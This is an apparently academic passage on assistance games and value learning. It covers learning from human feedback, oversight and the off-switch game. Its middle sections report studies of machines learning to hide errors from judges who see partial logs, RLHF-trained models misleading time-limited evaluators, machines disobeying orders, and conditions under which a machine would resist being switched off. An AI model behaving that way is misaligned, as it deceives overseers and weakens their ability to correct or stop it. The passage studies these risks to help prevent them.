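All these results assume that the human has a true reward function, which the machine may or may not find. A critic could object that people often have no such definite function. If the digits of a social security number change what somebody will pay for chocolate, perhaps she had no exact value for chocolate before anyone asked. The person who plans to eat at the vegetarian café and then gives in to a donut seems to prefer one thing at home and another at the shop door, and it isn't obvious which preference is the mistake.

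Reward functions are also restrictive, because they turn everything a person wants into numbers that the machine adds up over time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Skalse and Abate on the limits of reward functions for tasks that involve several objectives or attitudes to risk.

One answer is that the machine rarely needs an exact reward function. Whether the chocolate is worth $5 or $10 to her, she would rather have it than see the machine throw it away. The machine can act when all the plausible reward functions favor the same action, and otherwise leave the decision to the human. But this works only once somebody has decided which reward functions are plausible. There is no evening on which the four explanations of the quiet Friday all imply the same action.

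Another answer is to define the true reward function as the one a person would accept after careful reflection. This works for many ordinary mistakes, such as when a shopper overlooks the cheaper peanuts. Once she sees them, she will usually agree that she would have preferred them. The definition works less well when a person's conclusion depends on how they reflect, as it may for people who change their minds after each new argument. Armstrong and Mindermann describe philosophical proposals of this kind, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, as underdefined and disputed.

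A more modest answer is to treat a reward function as a description of a person rather than a fact hidden inside them. On this view, the true reward function is the one that best makes sense of the person by the standards people use to interpret each other. Normative assumptions are then part of what it means to say that somebody wants something, so behaviour alone can't replace them. But if Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, the same person may have two true reward functions, and the machine can't learn which one to use by watching her for longer.

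## Learning from judgments and orders instead of demonstrations

A human who can't do a task can often still judge the result. Someone who can't reach the top shelf can see that the bowls have fallen off it, and a diner who can't cook can say which of two soups is better. The human can also give orders without any skill at the task. In both cases the human is choosing among things the machine can do, so the machine doesn't have to guess what else the human could have done or translate human movements into its own.

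However, the human's limited time, memory and attention matter more, because the human now has to evaluate something they couldn't have produced. The difficulty depends on the task. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, even one they could never have solved, but checking a long tax return may take nearly as long as preparing it and requires much the same knowledge.

### Comparing results

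When people compare two sequences of behaviour, A and B, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

G is the total discounted reward of a sequence.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine G for every possible sequence, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so the machine can work out all the differences.

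Demonstrations can't achieve this, because they leave out anything the human can't do. But the proof assumes that people see everything that happens during a sequence and ignore what they expect to happen after it ends.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues model a human who sees only some observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The human then compares behaviours by their expected value under that belief. If the machine's designer uses the standard formula, which assumes the human sees everything, the machine learns how good its behaviour looks instead of how good it is.

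One of their examples is a machine that installs graphics software. It can skip the installation, attempt it openly, or attempt it with a command that hides any error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the human has to discover the problem later. If the log doesn't mention the software, the human thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the machine hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it skipped the installation, and so values that log at −1.

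| What the machine does | True value | Value as it looks to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The machine learns to hide its errors, even without any intention to deceive, because hiding them gets the best feedback. The human could prevent this by being more suspicious, but would have to believe the chance of a hidden failure is above 80 percent.

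Lang and colleagues prove that something like this always happens when the policy that looks best is truly worse than the best one, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof starts from an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy the machine picks has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. So the human either overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*. In the table, the human overestimates a hidden failure by 4 points. This failure happens half the time, so the overestimate accounts for the whole difference between 0.5 and 2.5.

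They call the second *overjustification*, giving up real value to make a good impression. They compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the full hour on last week's work. The adviser is better informed about the student's work, but the project suffers. Similarly, if a human distrusts silence, a machine may learn to print long logs that the human would rather not read.

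The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the human's beliefs are fixed. A perfectly rational human who knew the machine's policy exactly would make no error on average, because they would know what an empty log usually means, but they would also have little need for the log.

Knowing what the human believes after seeing each log helps the designer correct for what the human doesn't see, but some ambiguity may remain. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the machine suppressed errors. If the human assumes that 90 percent of successes happened without suppressing errors, the comparisons show only that a success is worth 6 on average. Both kinds of success could be worth 6, but a success without suppression could also be worth 5 and one with suppression 15, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. A machine that inferred the second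 pair of values would suppress errors even though its model of the human's beliefs was correct.

The human can't detect a change to the values if it averages to zero under the human's belief for every observation. According to Lang and colleagues, this ambiguity disappears exactly when no reward function, summed state by state, could produce such a change. Their example with the long logs meets this condition, so the human's comparisons in that example determine all the values up to a constant.

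Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated human on four versions of the two examples. The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four cases and standard learning in none, although they attribute one success to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values. Finding out what people believe is harder, since nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. They suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

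### Judges who run out of time

A human who can see all the relevant information may still not have time to examine it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people with little time could judge a language model before and after it was trained on feedback. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and argued for its answer. Evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language.

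The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one learned from general human preferences and one from judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly wrote simple tests.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
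| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

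These are small models from 2023, and later work has cast doubt on how the training produced the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published for a 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. Under these conditions, training can only teach a model to give answers that sound correct.

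Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the reward model and a newer language model, and had the language model reason before answering. With the general reward, training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on how it answered.

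In a response included in an online version of the critique, the original researchers defend the setup as realistic, arguing that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that people with little time can't check long articles. This fairly describes some judges. It also makes the experiment an example of the problem Lang and colleagues describe, in which the judge giving feedback can't see what matters. The experiment is weaker evidence about training in which the judge has the relevant information.

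The human results are still partly informative, because the evaluators did have the full passages, and in three minutes they accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the study, so it is unclear how often people would catch the newer model's remaining mistakes. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in production systems optimised for user feedback.

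### Extending a limited judge

If a result is too large for one person to check, the designer can try to divide the checking into parts small enough for one person. Suppose a machine reports the total of 1,024 receipts. Adding them up takes 1,023 additions of two numbers, and a different person can do each one without seeing the rest. But mistakes accumulate, so if each addition is right 99.9 percent of the time, all 1,023 are right only 36 percent of the time.

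Debate needs much less human work. Suppose a second machine disputes the total. The first machine must state a subtotal for each half of the receipts, and the second machine points to the half it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half, then the disputed quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single receipt, which the human can read. The human has done only ten additions, to check that each pair of subtotals adds up to the figure above it. If the original total was wrong, at least one subtotal must also have been wrong in every round, so a competent opponent can always lead the human to the error.

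The same idea could help with the hidden error messages. A second machine that sees every command could point out the one that suppressed them, so the human would need to read only that command.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions. The question has to break into parts that together determine the answer. This works for a sum, but may not work for judging whether a biography is fair. The opponent must be able to find the flaw and have a reason to report it, so debate doesn't help when both machines make the same mistake. The human must also judge the last step correctly, and a persuasive machine might win by choosing a last step that people tend to misjudge.

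Experiments on stories like those used by Wen and colleagues give debate some support. Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. The judges didn't have the full text, but a debater can settle many disputes by quoting it, which makes stories a favourable case for debate. Wen and colleagues also point out that most work on helping human judges through decomposition, criticism or debate hadn't tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors.

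Wen and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the judge by looking for signs of wrong answers in the model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

### Whether to obey

A human who gives orders must choose among the machine's actions and may choose badly. If the machine always obeys, its performance is exactly as good as the human's decisions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when a machine could do better by not always obeying.

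In their model, the human orders an action at each step, and the machine decides whether to carry it out. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights, and the human sometimes gives a poor order. Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as

Δ = E[reward for the machine's action − reward for the ordered action].

A machine that always obeys has no advantage over obedience, so its Δ is 0. The best machine uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Milli and colleagues prove that this machine's Δ is never negative, and that the machine always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

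The ordered action is one of the machine's options, so a machine that picks the best option can't expect, by its own estimate, to do worse than by obeying. If the human never errs, every set of weights that fits the orders makes the latest order the best action, so the machine has no reason to disobey. If the human does err, the machine eventually learns enough to recognise some of the errors.

The theorem assumes that the machine's model is correct, and a constructed example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. A human orders tea on nine days out of ten and coffee on the tenth. The right drink is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0.

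| | Machine always obeys | Machine always brings tea |
|---|---|---|
| Human always wants tea and sometimes misspeaks | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Human wants coffee on cold days | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A machine that doesn't record the temperature sees the same orders in both cases. If it treats the coffee orders as mistakes, it will be right about the first human and wrong about the second.

Milli and colleagues simulated such errors with a machine that used the weights under which the observed orders were most probable. When the machine had the correct features, its advantage rose to the maximum as it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the optimal orders. More irrational humans gave less informative orders, so the machine took longer to reach its eventual advantage, but that advantage was larger.

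When the machine's model left out features that mattered to the human, the machine obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning it would have done better by always obeying. When the model included features that didn't matter to the human, the machine obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but it still reached the highest possible advantage in the end. A designer who is unsure whether the temperature matters should therefore include it in the model.

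A machine can also look for signs that it is missing features. If it has the right features, it can nearly always find weights that would make a given order the best one. Milli and colleagues had their machine obey the first ten orders and test whether it could find such weights for each order separately. If it often couldn't, it kept obeying. This machine did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and as well when they weren't.

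The check can't catch every omission. In the drinks example, the machine can explain any single order for coffee by assuming that the human likes coffee. The conflict appears only when the machine considers several orders together, and then it looks just like human error. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

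### The order to stop

The most important order is the one to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a machine would let a human switch it off. The machine has a plan worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

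If the human is rational, they allow the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting for their decision is then never worse for the machine than the alternatives, because the plan goes ahead only if it isn't harmful. Waiting is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

Stuart Russell illustrates the benefit of asking first with a machine that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the machine treats every value to her from −40 to 60 as equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

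The value of asking falls if Alice makes mistakes. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. For a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting, compared with the best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of the human's approval) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the machine).

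The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow a plan when the plan is slightly better. The machine therefore has the most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the human can tell good plans from bad ones. If the machine is certain about U, it waits only for a perfectly rational human.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how few mistakes it takes to remove the incentive. He considers a machine that is more confident about the hotel, putting its value between −10 and 90. Alice's answer has a fixed probability of being misleading, perhaps because the machine mishears her or she is deceiving herself. The table compares this machine with the less confident one using the same calculation.

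| Machine's belief about the hotel | Books without asking | Asks, Alice never errs | Asks, Alice errs 5% of the time | Asking is worthwhile if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 1.2% |

The threshold also depends on which mistakes Alice makes. Neth gets 1.2 percent by assuming that she is as likely to reject a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one. If her mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, most of them are about hotels she barely likes or dislikes, and by my calculation she could be wrong about 8 percent of the time before asking stopped being worthwhile. So the incentive to ask is less fragile if people are careful when much is at stake, and most fragile if they are deceived or confused about important decisions.

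Milli and colleagues argue that a machine shouldn't always defer to somebody who makes mistakes, which is a natural reply to Neth. He accepts that not deferring can be rational from the machine's point of view. But this is reassuring only if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch approach was attractive because designers wouldn't need to specify the right reward function in advance. If they must instead specify the right initial beliefs about human preferences, the problem is probably just as hard.

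In the hotel example, suppose the machine believes the range is −10 to 90, the true range is −40 to 60, and Alice errs 5 percent of the time. The machine books without asking and earns 10 points on average, but asking would have earned 16.7. Forcing it to ask gains 6.7 points if its beliefs are wrong in this way and loses about 1.6 if they are right. A designer who thinks this error has at least a 20 percent chance should make the machine ask.

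Designers can't solve the problem just by making the machine less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to wait but is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the human is the machine's only source of information in their game, and that a machine with another source might disable the off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise treats the lack of another source as a condition on the result, along with how well calibrated the machine's beliefs are.

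The machine may also know things the human doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a machine with the right objective to resist being switched off. If a driver can't see the obstacle the car is swerving to avoid, an order to stop swerving is poor evidence of what the driver wants.

Another of Neth's objections applies even if Alice never errs. The argument for asking assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is sure it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute for any machine to be sure of always doing it. A machine that allows for its own errors may therefore sometimes have reason not to ask.

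## The machine's own limits

A machine doesn't always have the time or computing power to update its beliefs exactly, search thoroughly for good plans, or fully work out how the human will respond. Often the human is waiting while it computes. It must act before it has finished these calculations, so it needs a way to decide when to stop.

### What a second of thinking is worth

In 1991, Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way for a machine to decide whether to keep computing. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision, assuming the machine continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the thinking involved. When no computation has a positive value, the machine should stop and take the action that looks best.

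In a hypothetical example, a machine already has a usable plan. One more second of search has a 30 percent chance of finding an action that is 6 points better, but the delay reduces the score by 1 point. The expected net gain is 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8 points, so the machine should search for another second.

How long the machine should keep searching for a better action depends on what it learns from failing to find one. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a better action exists and, if it does, each second of search has a 50 percent chance of finding it. Each unsuccessful second then makes it less likely that a better action exists.

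| Unsuccessful seconds so far | Chance that a better action exists | Chance of finding it in the next second | Value of the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | −0.18 |

The machine should stop after two unsuccessful seconds, or as soon as it finds the better action. It will need a second attempt 70 percent of the time, so the chance to try again adds 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.2 points to the value of starting the search, for a total of 1 point.

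A machine that looks only at the next computation can stop too early. Suppose each second of computation subtracts 1 point, the first second only sets up a search, and the next has a 50 percent chance of gaining 6 points. The first second alone is worth −1, but the two together are worth 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1.

Considering more computations ahead also takes time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald considered it intractable to find the best sequence of computations. Even so, methods that look only one computation ahead have outperformed planners that don't reason about which computations to run.

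Deadlines cause another problem, described in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024). Two computations that take two seconds each may both look worthwhile, but a machine with three seconds left can finish only one. The value of each depends on what else the machine could do with the time, so the machine can't value them separately.

### When to ask instead

The machine can decide whether to ask the human a question in the same way it decides whether to compute further. An answer from the human and a computation of its own both give the machine information, but either is useful only if it can improve the decision.

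Suppose a machine is 70 percent sure that the human wants the room warmer and 30 percent sure that they want it cooler. Warming the room gains 5 points if the machine is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, for an average gain of 2. If the machine asked first, it could warm or cool the room as needed and gain 5 points. If interrupting the human loses 2 points, asking gains 3 points overall, which is 1 more than the average from warming the room without asking.

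Now suppose that a second of planning subtracts 1 point and doubles the effect of whatever the machine does, to 10 points if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. The average rises from 2 to 4, so planning brings a net gain of 1 point. Asking is then worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points. Better planning gives this machine more reason to ask, because a wrong guess would do more harm.

A machine that mistakes its 70 percent for certainty will plan but never ask. It expects planning to gain 5 points and lose 1 to delay, and expects to learn nothing from the human. It averages 3 points, when planning and then asking would have earned 7. Metareasoning can't correct this mistake, because the machine uses the same mistaken beliefs to decide what is worth thinking about.

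### Moral metareasoning

Russell's 2015 proposal has "moral metareasoning" in its title but doesn't define the term. The project summary on the Future of Life Institute's page applies the trade-off between deliberating and acting to a machine that can already reason about human preferences. Such a machine has to divide its time between working out what the human wants and working out how to achieve it.

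The two uses of time can compete. If the heating machine spent a second reviewing the human's past behaviour and became 90 percent sure of one preference or the other, its original plan would be worth 4 points instead of 2. A second of planning would produce the same gain.

The phrase doesn't seem to have caught on, and later research has mostly taken up the parts separately. Work on metareasoning usually gives the machine a known objective and penalizes it for deliberating. The algorithms for assistance games that followed the proposal treat the objective as uncertain but don't penalize deliberation. Their designers first had to find a way to solve the games at all.

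### Why assistance games are hard to solve

An assistance game is a kind of *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, a problem in which several parties cooperate but see different things. These problems are NEXP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The known general algorithms for solving them take doubly exponential time.

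The difficulty comes from each party's private history of observations. If a party makes one of two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. Its policy needs an action for each history, so with two actions to choose from, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of choices for the last step alone. Each party also has to allow for everything the others might have observed.

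In an assistance game, the only private information is what the human wants, θ, and the human learns it at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a problem for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees what the human and the machine both see. At each step it tells the machine what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "wash up if you mind noise, and otherwise go to bed".

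The remaining problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which one decision-maker acts without seeing the full state. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of states of the world and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. If the kitchen has two states and θ has ten possible values for how much the human minds noise, there are 20 hidden states. The machine no longer needs to store the whole history, because some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ.

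This is exponentially easier than the general problem but still hard. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so solving them is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The coordinator also has a great many actions to choose from, because each possible rule for the human counts separately. If Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the two parties' action sets, the number is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|.

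In the kitchen, where the human and the machine have two actions each, this comes to 2¹⁰ × 2 = 2,048. With twenty possible levels of how much the human minds noise, instead of ten, it is about 2.1 million.

### Games small enough to solve

The 2016 reduction also assumes a perfectly rational human who has coordinated with the machine in advance. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace this human with one who teaches but makes mistakes. The human still follows the Boltzmann formula, and the machine still updates its belief by Bayes' rule, from b to b′:

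P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(a, b; θ)) and b′(θ) ∝ P(a | θ)·b(θ).

Q(a, b; θ) is the value of action a to a human who wants θ when the machine's belief is b. It includes the help the human can expect after the machine interprets the action. The definition is circular because the interpretation depends on the action probabilities, which depend on Q, which depends on the interpretation. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, and at each step it searches for probabilities and interpretations that are consistent with each other. It assumes that the human can tell what the machine believes.

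The test used a simulated kitchen in which the human and the machine could both chop, but only the machine could purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup, but the machine believes they want salad. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A machine that expects the human to teach takes the pause as a sign that they don't want salad, and helps make soup. A standard machine sees the same actions but doesn't make that inference.

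With four possible recipes, the pair succeeded this often:

| Human's reliability β | Human ignores what the machine learns, standard machine | Human teaches, machine expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The human was a program that behaved exactly as the machine assumed, so these figures are a best case.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the long list of rules for the human. When the algorithm evaluates a plan for the machine, it already has the machine's response to every human action, so it can calculate what a human with each θ would do and ignore all the other rules. The number of actions to consider at each step falls from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|, which is 2 in the kitchen, and the solution is still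 optimal. The method also works for humans who make mistakes, if their choice probabilities depend only on the values of their actions.

In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the old exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods because it gives the human and the machine more actions. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds and the old one hadn't finished after two hours.

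For larger games, Malik and colleagues adapted approximate algorithms. One of these calculates values only for a sample of the machine's possible beliefs. Its error is at most

(Rmax − Rmin)·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards, and ε is the greatest distance from any belief the machine might reach to the nearest one in the sample. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 point out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing.

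The human's behavior also made a large difference. When the simulated human taught the machine, the pair made the right recipe more than 90 percent of the time, even if the human made random mistakes. When the human ignored the machine's need to learn, the pair succeeded about 70 percent of the time if the human was rational and 40 percent if not.

### Too many goals to list

These methods keep a probability for every possible goal. That is impossible in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into an ordinary POMDP, and first tried PPO, which learns from the reward alone. The resulting assistant could build a house it was shown but hardly helped when it had to guess the design. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost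 nothing.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the history so far to predict which type of block belongs in each of the 1,100 positions, what the human will do next, how good the situation is and which actions look promising. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures. The machine chooses its action based on the search results, and training then adjusts the network's predictions to better match those results and what actually happened.

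The table shows results with a simulated human on houses that weren't used in training.

| Machine | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |
| AssistanceZero, no search while building | 80.2% | 158 | 27% |

The last row is relevant to metareasoning. Once the network had learned the results of the search, searching again before each action gave no further benefit, so a machine penalized for delays should have skipped that search.

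The result also depends on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using recordings of five people building houses. Models that chose actions purely for reward predicted people badly and produced the least helpful machines. The best models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with a machine trained to imitate a human helper, and once with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating machine's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues call the gap between AssistanceZero and the expert sizeable.

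### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, from July 2026, provides one for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round the human has a preference and acts, the machine sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Even ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies.

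The algorithms avoid searching all of these by treating the machine's policy as a list that pairs each human action with a machine response. Whatever the human wants, they can use the item that suits them best. Adding an item never hurts, but it helps less as the list grows. For problems with such diminishing returns, efficient methods can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible total.

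In the long run, the human and the machine together earn at least this fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Their average shortfall below this level shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. If they agree on a code beforehand, four times as many rounds are enough to halve it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would give efficient randomised solutions to many problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

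A guarantee of 63 percent may not be enough to make the machine worth having. Suppose the best pair of policies earns 1 point per round, and the human would earn 0.9 with the machine switched off. The guarantee still allows an average of 0.63. But this is a worst-case result, and typical games may go much better. The guarantee also doesn't cover long tasks in which the human's preference stays the same.

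Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, also in July 2026, get an exact solution by restricting the kind of game. They use the round of reasoning from the block-building game, which is enough when each goal has its own actions and signalling loses nothing. One action then reveals the goal, and the machine can plan the rest of the game as if it had known the goal from the start. The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|, which is 250 for ten goals and five actions each for the human and the machine. If a condition fails, the algorithm reports this instead of returning a policy.

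If every goal needs at least one action of its own, many ordinary tasks would count as failures. The Minecraft game, for example, has only about 20,000 actions for its 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. In the paperclip game, a human who is nearly indifferent has to give up some value to signal this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the games in which an action only narrows down the possible goals.

### What approximation does to alignment

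A machine can have the right objective and still be useless or slightly harmful because it searches badly. The basic PPO machine received the same reward as its human partner and contributed nothing. Another of the 21 PPO versions that Laidlaw and colleagues tested shared this reward but had extra training signals for predicting the house and placing the right blocks. The simulated human completed 67.9 percent of the house with this version and 70.8 percent alone. Chance may explain some of the difference, since this version was among the worst of the 21. Malik and colleagues' cooking game gives clearer evidence. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 samples, a standard search algorithm earned 0.43 points on average and their modified version earned 0.63, although both had the same objective.

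Other approximations change the machine's incentives. The best PPO version was rewarded only for its own building actions, which made the reward less noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the machine might earn more reward by stopping the human from building and doing the work itself.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that the goal will be known after the next step, which is true in their games. Elsewhere, this assumption has a less visible effect. A machine that expects to learn the goal anyway has no reason to use a step to ask about it. A designer who made this assumption to save computing time could therefore remove the machine's incentive to consult the human, even though its objective was still correct.

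Poor search can also protect the human from a wrong objective. In the earlier example, where the machine draws plans at random, comparing 10 plans instead of 10,000 loses about 1.6 points if there are no traps, but avoids a loss of about 6.4 if there are. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's traffic experiment supports this, since only the larger networks learned to block the motorway entrance. The PPO machine that was rewarded for its own actions is weaker evidence. It didn't noticeably obstruct the human, and the pair completed slightly more of the house than the human did alone. But Laidlaw and colleagues don't report training AssistanceZero with the same reward, so we can't tell whether a better search would have found a way to exploit it.

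Designers can't rely on this protection, because it disappears when somebody runs the same machine on faster hardware. Limited computing power also makes a machine less able to work out what the human wants. In the soup example, the machine that reasoned less about the human's pause pursued the wrong meal.

So it matters which calculations a designer cuts. When the heating machine is wrong about the human, a second of planning doubles the loss from 5 points to 10, while a second of studying the human's past behaviour makes the mistake less likely. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt couldn't compare these two uses of computing power in their experiments, because they gave the machine a fixed proxy that more computation couldn't correct.
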